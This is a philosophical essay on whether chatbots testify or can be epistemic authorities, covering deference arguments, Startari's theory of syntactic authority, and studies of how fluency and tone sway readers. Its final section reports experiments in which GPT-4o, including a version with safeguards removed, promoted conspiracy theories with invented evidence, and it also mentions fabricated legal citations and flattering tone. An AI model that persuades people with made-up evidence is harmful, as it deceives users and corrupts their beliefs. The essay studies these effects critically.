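Freiman identifies three assumptions behind the usual view that machines can't testify. A testifier must intend to tell someone something, must be open to judgement as rational and responsible, and must be someone people can trust in the full sense. On a common view of trust, machines don't meet the third condition because they can fail us but can't betray us as a friend can.

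These assumptions lead to an awkward result. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded train announcements "fake testimony", yet she accepts that passengers who find out that a machine produced them can still have good reason to believe them. If so, people can gain beliefs from statements in ordinary language without receiving testimony. Freiman proposes calling this *AI-testimony* when three conditions hold:

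1. The output states something that can be true or false.
2. The system generated and delivered it with no other human directly involved.
3. To the person receiving it, the output seems similar to a human's.

Both figures Nadia received meet these conditions, including the wrong one. The concept therefore classifies an output but doesn't show that anyone should believe it. Human testimony can also be false, but the person who gave it can be asked to answer for it. Freiman's proposal still accounts for human responsibility by considering the people and organisations behind the system.

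### Whether the dispute is only about the word "assert"

One way to test this is to see what the different views imply for Nadia:

| View | Who asserted "eight"? | Who is answerable? | What could entitle Nadia to believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butlin and Viebahn | Not the chatbot | People who use it to speak for them | Evidence that it was trained to be accurate and is |
| Williams and Bayne | The chatbot, partly | The chatbot only in a limited sense | Its record, and how well it defends the answer |
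| Mallory | A fictional adviser | Only real people | The reliability of the software |
| Leighton | Nobody in the full sense | Developers, deployers and users | Checks that would expose an error |
| Freiman | The chatbot, as AI-testimony | The people behind it | Evidence that the system is reliable |

The answers differ most in the second column. In the third, people are wholly or mainly responsible on every view. The last column goes partly beyond what the views' proponents argue, but none of the views seems to give Nadia a reason to believe "eight" merely because the chatbot stated it. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about how to use the word "assert".

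Other writers also disagree mainly about the word "assert". DeVilling thinks that a model that outputs "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar makes an assertion without justification. Leighton would deny that the model had made a commitment of its own. Both can agree that the user has no good reason to go to the meeting at three. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever note that some theories define assertion by its norms, and others by its causes, its effects or the commitments that come with it. They expect that philosophers could develop a less human-centred notion of assertion that fits machines. Williams and Bayne reply that someone would have to show that the new notion was better than the existing ones, and not merely that it more readily counted chatbots' outputs as assertions.

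Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that human and machine speech differ in more than whether the word "assert" applies. Human assertion at its best depends on *discursive respect*, which means that the speaker takes account of what her listener is trying to find out and is disposed to get it right for him. The argument doesn't rest on the word alone because, if a computer and an airport employee make the same announcement over the same loudspeaker, passengers seem to learn from both in the same way. Someone who says that only the employee "asserts" it may have won only a "terminological victory".

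He argues that people who are shown this respect in a cooperative conversation must return it. Since people owe chatbots no such respect, chatbots can't have shown them any. Someone who already thought that chatbots showed respect would probably reject the premise that people owe them none. But the basic difference is plausible. Nadia's pharmacist might ask about her age and other medicines because he wants her to be safe. A chatbot may ask the same questions, and if it does so reliably, Nadia may be just as safe. The remaining difference is how each source connects her to the truth, and agreeing on a definition of assertion wouldn't remove it.

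Some factual questions also remain, such as whether a chatbot has interests, whether training gave its outputs the function of being true, and whether a correction lasts beyond one conversation. The last question matters most to the next person who asks about the tablets, and anyone can test it without a theory of assertion.

### Who could vouch for the output instead

People often speak for others. In an example from the philosopher Philip Nickel, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to a shop to buy flour. He is responsible for the request even though she says the words. Perhaps a chatbot can speak for a company in the same way.

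But nobody at the company decided to say "eight". Stone and Stojnić contrast chatbots with a bank's form letters and the signs at a railway station, whose designers planned how the system would put its information into words. A chatbot's developers didn't plan its individual sentences. Williams and Bayne also mention a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. A proxy who reads out a script only delivers someone else's assertion, which seems to understate what chatbots do. A spokesperson who chooses her own words makes her own assertions about what her employer thinks, so a chatbot in that role would need the abilities in dispute.

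These are good reasons to doubt that the company asserted the dose. But a company can answer for something it didn't individually approve, as a manufacturer does when it guarantees every kettle it sells. Green and Michel give the example of a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses every fine the system issues. Williams and Bayne object that this covers only systems that speak for a particular organisation, not general-purpose chatbots. This does limit the argument, but medical advice may be a case where an organisation should accept responsibility for what its system says.

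A hospital, for instance, could restrict a chatbot to doses from its approved list, have pharmacists check samples of the answers, and promise to correct errors for every patient who received them. Nadia would then have the hospital's assurance as well as the chatbot's output. A company that offers a general chatbot and tells users to check important answers has not given this kind of assurance, though it may still have legal duties.

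A person can also vouch for an output by adopting it. If a nurse copies "eight" from a chatbot into a patient's instructions, she has asserted it, and the patient can hold her responsible for it even though she didn't work it out herself.

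## Whether a language model can be an epistemic authority

A chatbot that can't vouch for a dose may still be right about doses more often than the person asking. If Nadia knew it was, she would have a good reason to accept its answer over her own guess, and the chatbot would seem to be an epistemic authority for her on doses. Some philosophers accept this and want to change the definition of authority to fit this conclusion. Others think authority requires more than a good record of being right. In practice, a good overall record may also be weak evidence that the chatbot is right about the question she is asking.

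### Replacing one's own reasons

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski gave the best-known account of epistemic authority in a 2012 book. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she explains that she wanted to show how people who value their autonomy can still rationally believe things on authority, including that of institutions such as the Catholic Church.

Zagzebski's central claim is the *preemption thesis*. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority*, it holds that an authority's belief gives a person a reason that replaces the person's other reasons and isn't simply added to them. Suppose a walker thinks a mushroom is safe because it smells pleasant and looks like one she has eaten before, but a mushroom expert tells her that it is poisonous. On Zagzebski's view, the walker should set her own reasons aside and believe the expert, rather than weigh those reasons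 against the expert's word.

Zagzebski modelled this on Joseph Raz's account of political and practical authority. Roughly, Raz held that a guide has authority over a climber if the climber will do better at what she already has reason to do, such as getting down alive, by following the guide's instructions than by judging each slope herself. Keren (2014), in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepts preemption but argues that Raz's justification doesn't carry over to belief. One clear difference is that the climber can turn left on the guide's orders while still thinking that the path on the right is safer, but she can't believe that the left path is safer while thinking the opposite.

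The main argument for preemption compares track records, and *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) applies it to AI systems. Suppose a user answers 70 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly and a source answers 90 percent correctly. She stays at 70 percent if she keeps her own answer whenever they disagree, but reaches 90 percent if she always adopts the source's answer.

Compromises also seem to do worse than full deference. If the two make their mistakes independently, 100 questions should divide like this:

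| | Source right | Source wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User right | 63 | 7 |
| User wrong | 27 | 3 |

They disagree on 34 questions. If the user keeps her own answer on a random half of those, she gets 80 right, which is 10 fewer than the source.

But people don't have to choose their exceptions at random. Suppose she overrides the source on only five questions, where she has evidence it lacks, and is right on four of them. She then gets 93 right, more than the source does alone. Overriding helps whenever more than half of her overrides are right. So the argument is a good reason not to override a better source out of stubbornness, but it doesn't show that she should never override it.

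Her own reasons also affect how confident she should be. When she and the source agree, they are right about 95 percent of the time. When they disagree, the source is right only about 79 percent of the time. A user who discarded her own reasons would be 90 percent confident in both cases, and the difference could matter for a decision about medicine. These figures support the argument in Lackey's *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with them.

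Jäger (2015), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, calls preemption a "Hobbesian approach", after Hobbes, who wanted subjects to submit to a sovereign. As Lange describes this line of criticism, preemption cuts people off from the grounds of their own beliefs. For example, a student who had proved a theorem would have to stop relying on her proof once her teacher confirmed the result.

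Lange thinks AI makes the usual objections to preemption stronger. A user may assume that a system with a good record has already considered her reasons when it hasn't. If she drops her reasons and the system gives none in return, she is left with a bare verdict. He proposes a *total evidence* view, on which an AI system's output counts strongly but doesn't replace the user's reasons. She should defer to a system with an established advantage unless one of four things is true:

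- *Domain mismatch:* the question lies outside the subjects on which people have validated the system.
- *Unreliability:* there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- *Conflicting authority:* a comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- *New evidence:* the user has reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

This is closer to preemption than it sounds, because the user still ordinarily believes whatever the system outputs. The main difference is that she has to keep her own reasons in mind to recognise the exceptions.

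### Redefining authority

The preemption thesis refers to what an authority believes, and it is unclear whether a language model believes anything. But Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that Zagzebski's authorities can include objects and even strategies, provided a conscientious person would let them "stand in for" her in trying to reach the truth, so Zagzebski's account doesn't clearly exclude a chatbot.

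In 2025 the philosopher Rico Hauswald proposed changing the definition of epistemic authority so that it clearly includes AI systems. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) describes his reasoning. On the standard view, an authority knows or understands much more about a subject than a novice does. If models have no beliefs, they know and understand nothing, so they can't be authorities. Yet people's relationships with chatbots resemble their relationships with experts in several ways. To resolve this conflict, Hauswald thought one could deny that models are authorities, accept that they have beliefs, or revise the standard view, and he chose the last.

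On his definition, a user defers to a model when she treats its outputs as strong enough indicators of truth for her to believe what they suggest. The outputs are suitable indicators if they are reliably related to the truth. A chatbot could therefore be an authority on capital cities if its answers about them were reliable enough, whether or not it knew anything.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that this definition is too broad. The rings in a tree trunk reliably indicate the tree's age, so by this definition they would be an epistemic authority on its age. Bell thinks the definition reduces authority to mere reliability.

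The tree does seem different from a doctor, but perhaps because of how people rely on them rather than because the tree lacks a mind. A forester knows why trees add rings and can tell when a bad year might have spoiled the count, so she uses her own judgement when she trusts the rings. A patient usually can't assess a diagnosis that way and has to depend on the doctor. A chatbot's user is often more like the patient. A definition of epistemic authority that required this kind of dependence could exclude the forester's tree and still include some chatbots.

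Bell's other objection is that a new definition wouldn't help people decide what to believe. Suppose two chatbots disagree about whether a mushroom is edible. Someone who considers both of them authorities still doesn't know which to believe. Bell suggests reasoning about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, while remembering that this is only a way of modelling them. When human experts disagree, a layperson can look at their track records, what other experts think, and whether any of them is biased or has an interest in the answer. Bell thinks the same evidence should help a layperson choose between two AI systems.

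This is sensible advice, but some of the evidence may be weaker for AI. If five doctors examine a patient separately and reach the same diagnosis, their agreement is good evidence for it, but five chatbots that learned from much the same text could agree because they all picked up the same mistake. A human expert's record on one question also tends to be a good guide to her competence on related ones, but a model's record may not be.

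### Why some philosophers refuse

Mizrahi offers two arguments against treating language models as authorities worthy of "epistemic respect". The first is that they don't deserve it if they are bullshit machines, and the second is that they don't if they can't take responsibility for their outputs.

The argument from bullshit can't rest only on a model's lack of concern for truth, because a compass also lacks that concern and is still reliable. The argument would work if a model's outputs didn't indicate what is true, but whether they do depends on the model and the subject. Anyone who infers unreliability from indifference to truth faces the question in the title of Hauswald's reply, *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?*, published in early 2026 by the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective.

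Mizrahi could reply that respect requires more than reliability. People respect a good doctor partly because she cares about getting the diagnosis right, and a reliable machine gives them no such reason. But if a caring doctor and a more accurate machine gave different diagnoses, respect for the doctor wouldn't determine which one the patient should believe.

Whether a source can be held responsible for what it says affects how much reason we have to believe it. A pharmacist who could lose her licence has a reason to be careful, which is some evidence that her good record will continue. If a language model can't be held responsible, that evidence has to come from something else, such as regular testing or penalties for the company that runs it.

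*Experts or Authorities?* (Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, 2024) separates expertise from authority and argues that AI systems can't have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions. The 2023 version gives two reasons: expertise requires a connection to understanding that AI systems lack, and intellectual abilities that they don't show. The 2024 article allows AI systems only "weak authority in certain contexts", according to *New Publication*, a summary by the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine.

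The 2023 version also describes a hybrid of a person and an AI system. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini think that if the person successfully integrates the system into her work, the two together can be both an expert and an authority. For example, a radiologist might know that an imaging system is good at finding small tumours but often mistakes old scars for new disease. Patients would then have reason to trust the radiologist and the system together, even if they had no reason to trust the system alone. This seems plausible for specialists, but most people who ask a chatbot about a medical scan don't know what mistakes the chatbot tends to make.

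### Experts and instruments

Philosophers also disagree about whether an AI system is more like an expert or an instrument. Boisseau has criticised descriptions of high-performing systems as able to "make decisions" or "issue diagnoses", and in a 2026 article she argued against the popular analogy between AI and human experts. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (2026), Majszak and Sartori reply that the analogy was meant to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also argue that a system could be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

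The label matters because people have different reasons for believing instruments and experts. People who use a mercury thermometer can learn why it works, and from that they can work out when it will fail. Mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so they know without testing that the thermometer won't work below that temperature. They can't explain an expert's judgement in this way, but they can ask the expert for reasons, and a good expert will usually warn them when a question is outside her field.

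A chatbot has some features of both an instrument and an expert, but may not give users the full benefits of either. Developers can test it on thousands of questions, as they would an instrument. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues (2024), in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, point out that users can also ask it follow-up questions and challenge its mistakes, as they would with an expert. But no one has a theory that predicts where a chatbot will fail as precisely as mercury's freezing point predicts where a mercury thermometer will, and a chatbot's warnings are less dependable than a good expert's.

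Without such a theory, users have to rely heavily on the system's record. Beisbart thinks AlphaFold 2's record is enough to justify believing its next prediction. But the philosopher Eamon Duede argues that neither deep learning's general success in science nor a particular model's past results on new data are enough to justify believing that the model is reliable.

Duede's position seems too strict for AlphaFold 2 when the next protein resembles the many it has already predicted correctly. His doubt is more persuasive when the next case is different, because a record of past success doesn't show which differences matter. This problem often arises with chatbots, since the same system may be asked about France's capital and then about a rare disease.

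Other writers doubt that either label is enough. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, notes a widely held view that scientists who depend on work they can't check need to trust one another, and that people can trust only agents who are accountable. An instrument isn't such an agent, so a system that researchers can neither inspect nor hold to account doesn't fit this view. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, describe language models as *epistemic agents* because they pursue tasks such as finding information and shape what the public knows. The term describes a role, which a model can have without performing it well.

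### When reliability varies from question to question

Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, starts with a low standard of trust. He believes an online shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock, although he knows it could be wrong. He asks whether people can trust a chatbot even that much. One overall accuracy figure isn't enough to answer this, because a chatbot's accuracy depends on the version, the subject and the wording of the question.

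Suppose a source is right 98 percent of the time on half of a user's questions and 50 percent of the time on the rest. Its average is 74 percent. The user is right 70 percent of the time on both halves. Her results depend on when she defers:

| When she defers | Strong half | Weak half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Always | 98 | 50 | 74 |
| Only where the source is strong | 98 | 70 | 84 |
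| Only where the source is weak | 70 | 50 | 60 |

She gains 4 points by always deferring and 14 by deferring only where the source is strong. The track-record argument relies only on the averages, 74 for the source and 70 for her, so it supports always deferring, which gives up 10 of the 14 points she could gain.

To get the rest, she needs a clue to which half a question belongs to. If the clue is right a fraction s of the time on each half, and she defers whenever it indicates that the source is strong, her average in percent is

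$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[98s + 70(1-s)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[70s + 50(1-s)\right] = 60 + 24s$$

If the clue is no better than a coin toss, she gets 72 percent, which is less than the 74 percent she would get by always deferring. She does better than always deferring only if the clue is right more than about 58 percent of the time.

The source could provide the clue itself by declining to answer the questions in its weak half. It would then answer only 49 percent of all the questions correctly, down from 74 percent, but the user would get 84 percent right because she would answer the other half herself.

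If the source doesn't decline to answer, the user has to look elsewhere for clues about whether the answer is right. Magnus considers several methods that people use with other sources and finds problems with each. One is to judge the style, since people who write like physicists usually know some physics, because they tend to learn the facts along with the language. Models learn to produce the style whether or not the content is right, so their correct and incorrect answers look much the same.

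Authorship is often another clue to whether an article is worth reading. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that a respected colleague's effort to choose the right words is a reason to take an article seriously. If a model wrote it and the colleague merely approved it afterwards, the reader has less reason to do so. The model's authorship doesn't make the article's argument any worse, but a reader who can't examine every argument needs some way to choose among them.

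Checking whether an answer is plausible catches only obvious errors. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a name that appears in only a few papers. It once answered that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which the name alone shows is wrong. But some of its other answers attributed the thesis to a James, a Rudner and a Douglas, and these could sound plausible even when they were wrong.

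A user can also test a source on things she already knows. This works for most sources because their reliability is unlikely to end exactly where her knowledge does. Magnus found that ChatGPT could explain a well-known argument about inductive risk quite well, but then described the closely related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis incorrectly. A reader who knew only the well-known argument would have found ChatGPT reliable on it and trusted it about the thesis.

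Language models make more errors on topics that few people have written about, and users are less likely to know about those topics too. So a user and a model may lack knowledge of roughly the same topics.

In the worked example, suppose instead that the user is right 90 percent of the time on the strong half and 50 percent on the weak half, which still averages 70. Deferring only on the strong half then gives her 74 percent, no more than always deferring. In that case, knowing where the source is weak helps only if she can look up the answer somewhere better.

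A user also cannot assume that a language model is reliable on every famous subject. In March 2023, Heersmink or a colleague asked Google Search and ChatGPT when Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa*. Google's highlighted answer was 1503, while ChatGPT's was 1802. One question to an early chatbot shows little about current error rates, but it does show that a wrong answer can look as ordinary as a right one.

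Magnus's remaining suggestion is to consult several sources, but he thinks that asking several chatbots, or the same one several times, is little better than asking once. That seems too pessimistic. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 gave far fewer wrong answers when it declined any question on which its two attempts conflicted. A model that is guessing a birthday may well guess differently the next time, so conflicting answers are a useful sign that it is guessing. Agreement is less informative, because a model that learned a common misconception may repeat it every time.

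Magnus based his examples on ChatGPT as it was in 2023 and argued that a chatbot "has no model of the world". Later work on models' internal states makes that claim harder to defend. But his practical problem doesn't depend on it, because the user sees only the answer, even if the model represents many facts internally.

Lange's conditions for withholding deference are also hard to apply to a general chatbot, because a user may not know which subjects anyone has validated it on or what evidence its answer leaves out. A system that reads chest X-rays has a fairly clear domain, and doctors can check an odd result against other evidence. For this reason, Lange thinks some medical imaging systems come close to justifying deference, though he thinks few current AI systems easily meet his requirements.

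Asking about authority one subject at a time is therefore more useful. Lange adopts a definition from Jäger on which a source is an authority for a particular person on a particular subject at a particular time. A chatbot could be an authority on drug doses for Nadia but not for her pharmacist. It could also stop being one after an update, perhaps without either of them noticing.

### Reliability without understanding

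People may want more from a source than reliability. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishes reliability from *reflective justification*, which requires understanding the grounds for a belief. A student who accepts from a good textbook that the square root of two is irrational has a reliable belief. If she works through the proof, she also has reflective justification. Hila argues that language models offer at most reliability, because they pass on information whose grounds people have already established.

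Hila is mainly concerned about widespread reliance on models. If correct answers are always available, people have less reason to understand them, and may become worse at their jobs and at their duties as citizens. Lange similarly worries that doctors who always defer to a system will lose the skill to notice its mistakes. In the worked example, if lack of practice reduced the user's own accuracy from 70 to 60 percent, her accuracy with selective deference would fall from 84 to 79 percent. Experiments are needed to establish whether people do lose skills this way, and the answer probably depends on how they use the model. A student could, for example, ask a chatbot to explain each step of a proof until she understood it.

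New mathematics is a problem for Hila's claim that models only pass on what people have established. As Beisbart notes, OpenAI claimed in 2026 that a system of 10,000 AI agents had solved one of the millennium problems by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, although disputes about the discovery remain. If the claim is right, the system established a new result. It relied on axioms and rules of inference that people had established, but so does a human mathematician who proves something new.

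Suppose a model produced a proof too long for any mathematician to follow, and a proof checker accepted every step. Mathematicians would have excellent grounds for believing the theorem, but those grounds would be the checker's reliability. They could understand why the checker accepts only valid proofs without understanding why the theorem is true. Hila allows for something like this, since one condition for reflective knowledge is that people who can't evaluate a claim directly should evaluate the reliability of its source, as mathematicians who had examined the checker would have done.

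They would still lack a valuable understanding of the proof. Someone who knows only that the checker accepted it can use the theorem, but may not know how to extend it, whereas someone who understands the proof can often explain which assumptions matter and adapt the method to another problem. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini could say that an expert needs this understanding. But if the model could also explain the assumptions and adapt the proof, it would be harder to deny that it had the abilities they associate with expertise.

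The proof wouldn't make the model an epistemic authority, because nobody would have to take its word for the theorem. That would change if the model answered "true" or "false" to open conjectures without proofs. If mathematicians later proved that 99 of its first 100 answers were right, they would have to decide whether to believe the next one. On Duede's view, the record alone wouldn't be enough to justify believing it, but on Beisbart's it might be, provided the next conjecture was similar to the earlier ones.

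## How fluent text gains authority without evidence of truth

A mathematician who believes a model's next answer because 99 of its last 100 were right has a reason to believe it. Most people who ask a chatbot a question have no such record, yet many accept the clear, confident paragraph they get. Some writers think language models gain influence this way because readers respond to a text's form, such as its grammar, tone and length. If so, a chatbot could influence people as an authority would, even on subjects where nobody has good reason to defer to it.

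### Plausibility in place of judgement

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, list seven differences between how people and language models reach judgements:

| Difference | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from the senses and social life | Start from text |
| Parsing | Take in a whole situation | Split text into tokens |
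| Experience | Draw on memories and a feel for how objects and people behave | Draw on associations between words |
| Motivation | Have emotions and goals | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason about causes | Rely on correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice their doubts and can withhold judgement | Must always produce an output |
| Value | Stake their morals and reputation on a judgement | Predict a probable next token |

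Some of these contrasts are too sharp. A model has to output something, but it can output "I don't know", and some current models decline most of the questions they can't answer correctly. Probes detect an internal difference between true and false continuations for simple facts, which is hard to reconcile with Quattrociocchi and colleagues' further claim that nothing inside a model separates the two.

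They worry most about what happens to the people who read the output. They call it *Epistemia*, a condition in which "linguistic plausibility substitutes for epistemic evaluation". Suppose Nadia looks up the maximum dose of her medicine with a search engine. She gets a leaflet, a pharmacy's website and a forum, and has to decide which to believe. A chatbot gives her one well-written sentence, so she can get an answer without judging anything.

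People have some reason to be swayed by good writing. As Magnus pointed out, someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics. Confidence has a similar effect. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a mock trial in which jurors found confident witnesses more credible, and a later experiment in which people learned only with experience to discount a witness's misplaced confidence. A chatbot's user may not get that experience, because no one tells her which of its past answers were wrong.

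They also argue that Epistemia persists even when the answers are accurate, because the harm lies in skipping the evaluation. But Nadia skips most of the evaluation when she reads the leaflet too, since she doesn't examine the clinical trials behind the number four. If that were harmful in itself, nearly all learning from experts would be harmful, including justified deference. The leaflet seems better because somebody checked it. A hospital could also check its chatbot's answers about doses, so the problem can't come only from the design of language models, though they claim it does. They would reply that such checks are only partial remedies, and can make a system more persuasive without making it answerable for what it produces.

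Epistemia also depends on what users do. Someone who checks the leaflet after reading the chatbot's answer has evaluated that answer, however the model works. Researchers therefore have to measure how common epistemia is.

### Startari's theorem

The linguist Agustin Startari makes a stronger claim, that authority in these systems needs only form. In *When Language Follows Form, Not Meaning* (2025), he argues that a model selects each word to fit the words before it, and that meaning plays no part. He writes that "grammar becomes a proxy for truth" and "fluency replaces reference," so people trust the output because it flows.

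He calls his central claim the theorem of disconnected syntactic authority. It holds that authority can operate "without subject, truth, or consequence", meaning that nobody speaks, nothing has to be true, and nobody answers for the result. In *AI Syntactic Power and Legitimacy* (Startari, 2026), one example is a clause that a model drafts on request: "The parties shall maintain confidentiality regarding all disclosed information." No lawyer composed it, but he thinks people accept it because it has the form of a legal clause. He draws five corollaries:

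- Readers obey form, whatever the content.
- Truth becomes optional.
- No one bears the consequences of a false or harmful output.
- Readers mistake fluency for validity.
- Outputs take effect without anyone interpreting them.

Startari (2025), in *AI and Syntactic Sovereignty*, sets three conditions for a structure to have real effects without referring to anything. It must be coherent, it must be repeatable without losing its function, and the system that receives it must be able to act on it. He also gives a formula:

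$$R(x,t) = \{\,S \mid \Delta S = 0 \;\wedge\; \Omega(S) > \theta \;\wedge\; \Phi(S,x,t) \in \Sigma\,\}$$

Here S is a structure, such as a sentence or a score. ΔS = 0 means S contains no contradiction, and Ω(S) > θ means the system can process S well enough. Φ is the effect S has at the point (x, t), and Σ is the set of effects the system recognises. A credit score of 580 would qualify if the bank's software could read it and the bank then refused the loan, even if the applicant would have repaid the loan in full.

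Startari's formula only defines which structures he counts as valid. It doesn't show that readers grant authority to form alone. Before introducing the theorem, he gives four examples that he says "converge" on it: risk scores in American courts, medical diagnoses, credit scores and synthetic images. Examples can suggest a theorem but can't prove it. Establishing how judges, patients or bank clerks react to a text takes evidence about them, which a definition can't provide.

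The examples also suggest that authority depends on institutions as well as form. American judges consider scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, because courts have adopted it. If a stranger mailed a judge the same score in the same layout, it would have no standing. The confidentiality clause binds nobody until the parties sign it. Startari says that legitimacy of this kind needs no institutional context, but his third condition requires a system that recognises the output and acts on it, and in a court or a bank that system is an institution.

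Startari has published most of this work himself, through open repositories such as Zenodo and Figshare. He describes *When Language Follows Form, Not Meaning* as peer-reviewed, but all eight works in its main reference list are his own. There is little sign here that other specialists have tested the argument, though it could still be sound.

### What would refute it

In 2025 Startari wrote that the structures he describes "are not falsifiable in empirical terms". His 2026 book improves on this by listing three findings that would count against the theorem:

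1. An institution systematically rejects outputs that have the same form as those it accepts, without knowing where they came from.
2. Institutions routinely assign responsibility for a machine's outputs without having to find a human author.
3. Professional readers, doing their ordinary work, judge outputs by standards that don't depend on fluency.

Startari's first test could hardly fail, because it requires the outputs to differ from accepted ones only in their origin, which the institution must not know. The institution would then have no basis for deciding differently, whether it normally responded to form or to content. The second test is about liability law, and neither result would show why people believe what they read.

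The third is a real test because it would show whether readers notice truth when fluency stays the same. One well-known case suggests that some do. In 2023 two lawyers filed a brief in federal court in New York that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The brief looked ordinary enough to be filed, but the opposing lawyers couldn't find the cases, and the judge fined the two who filed it. Startari could fairly answer that one case with a motivated opponent is weak evidence about routine paperwork that nobody has a reason to dispute.

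Startari has published plans for further measurements, but reports that they haven't been carried out. One study would run a thousand institutional prompts under five templates. It would measure how the model's wording assigns the right to decide, but not whether anybody obeys it.

In the 2026 book, Startari explains that his claims concern "how authority is received", so the theorem is about influence, which even a quack can have. He also concludes that knowledge can no longer be defined exclusively by correspondence to reality, but this doesn't follow. A quack's diagnosis is wrong if his patients don't have the disease, however many of them believe him. The theorem might explain why people believe a chatbot, but it can't show that they have good reason to.

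### Length, wording and tone

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can judge an answer from its text. They showed 301 people in the United States questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. The researchers also calculated the model's confidence in each answer from its token probabilities, which participants couldn't see.

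The models' probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 75 to 78 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. People who read the models' ordinary explanations managed only 59 to 60 percent. So the models had useful information about their own uncertainty, contrary to the metacognition row of the fault-line table, but their explanations didn't convey it.

On the multiple-choice questions, people also thought the models were right more often than they were. Part of this overestimate may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 got only 55 percent right and PaLM 2 only 50 percent. Someone with a reasonable idea of how these models usually perform would have overestimated their accuracy on this set. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling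 right answers from wrong ones.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest versions gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", in about nine words. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which were right. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

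This is good evidence that a longer explanation can make readers more confident without making them more knowledgeable. But length isn't purely a matter of form, because a long explanation also contains reasons. Most participants didn't know the subjects and couldn't assess those reasons, while a physicist might have used the extra eighty words to find the mistake.

Wording also had a strong effect. "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence in an answer, as it should. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, people estimated more accurately how likely the model was to be right. People's sensitivity to wording lets a chatbot mislead them, but it could also help them if developers made the chatbot's expressions of doubt match its chance of being wrong. The matched wording didn't improve participants' own answers to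 the questions, perhaps because someone who learns that a model is unsure still doesn't know the right answer.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, come closer to isolating the effect of style. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot that was right half the time. Half the participants saw neutral answers, and the rest saw the same answers rewritten in a friendly tone, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!" When the chatbot was wrong, the friendly tone roughly doubled the odds that a participant would choose its answer.

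Since both versions gave the same facts, this effect must come from the style. The evidence for it is not very strong, though. The effect was not statistically significant when the chatbot was right, or over all the questions together. When the chatbot was wrong, the friendly version did not significantly reduce the number of right answers, since people who rejected the chatbot's answer could still choose one of two other wrong options.

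The same experiment also shows that readers' judgements can depend partly on truth, not just style. Yazan and colleagues gave the right and wrong answers a similar structure, but the odds that participants would agree with the chatbot were about three times as high when it was right. Participants could search the web, and some knew the subject. They were also paid volunteers, whereas Startari tested professional readers.

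### Persuasion with and without the facts

A chatbot has more time to argue in a long conversation than in a short answer. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. A separate fact-checking system classified 91 percent of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

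The first three experiments used GPT-4o in different forms. The table gives the average change in belief, and the share of the chatbot's claims that the fact-checking system rated as false when it argued for the theory:

| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for | Arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
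| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

In the first two experiments, the chatbot was about as good at spreading the theories as at countering them. One participant began 49 percent confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour, and was 99 percent confident after a conversation in which standard GPT-4o invented evidence. The researchers then had the chatbot correct its false claims, and the participant's confidence fell to 10 percent.

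The third row shows that content matters as well as fluency. Telling the chatbot to use only accurate arguments cut its power to promote the theories by about two-thirds, but hardly affected its power to argue against them. Part of the drop came from the 15 percent or so of conversations in which it didn't argue for the theory, and often argued against it instead. But even when it did argue for the theory, it had only 64 percent of the standard version's effect. If fluent text were enough, removing the false evidence should have made little difference. The instruction may also have made the chatbot sound more cautious, so this is not a perfect test.

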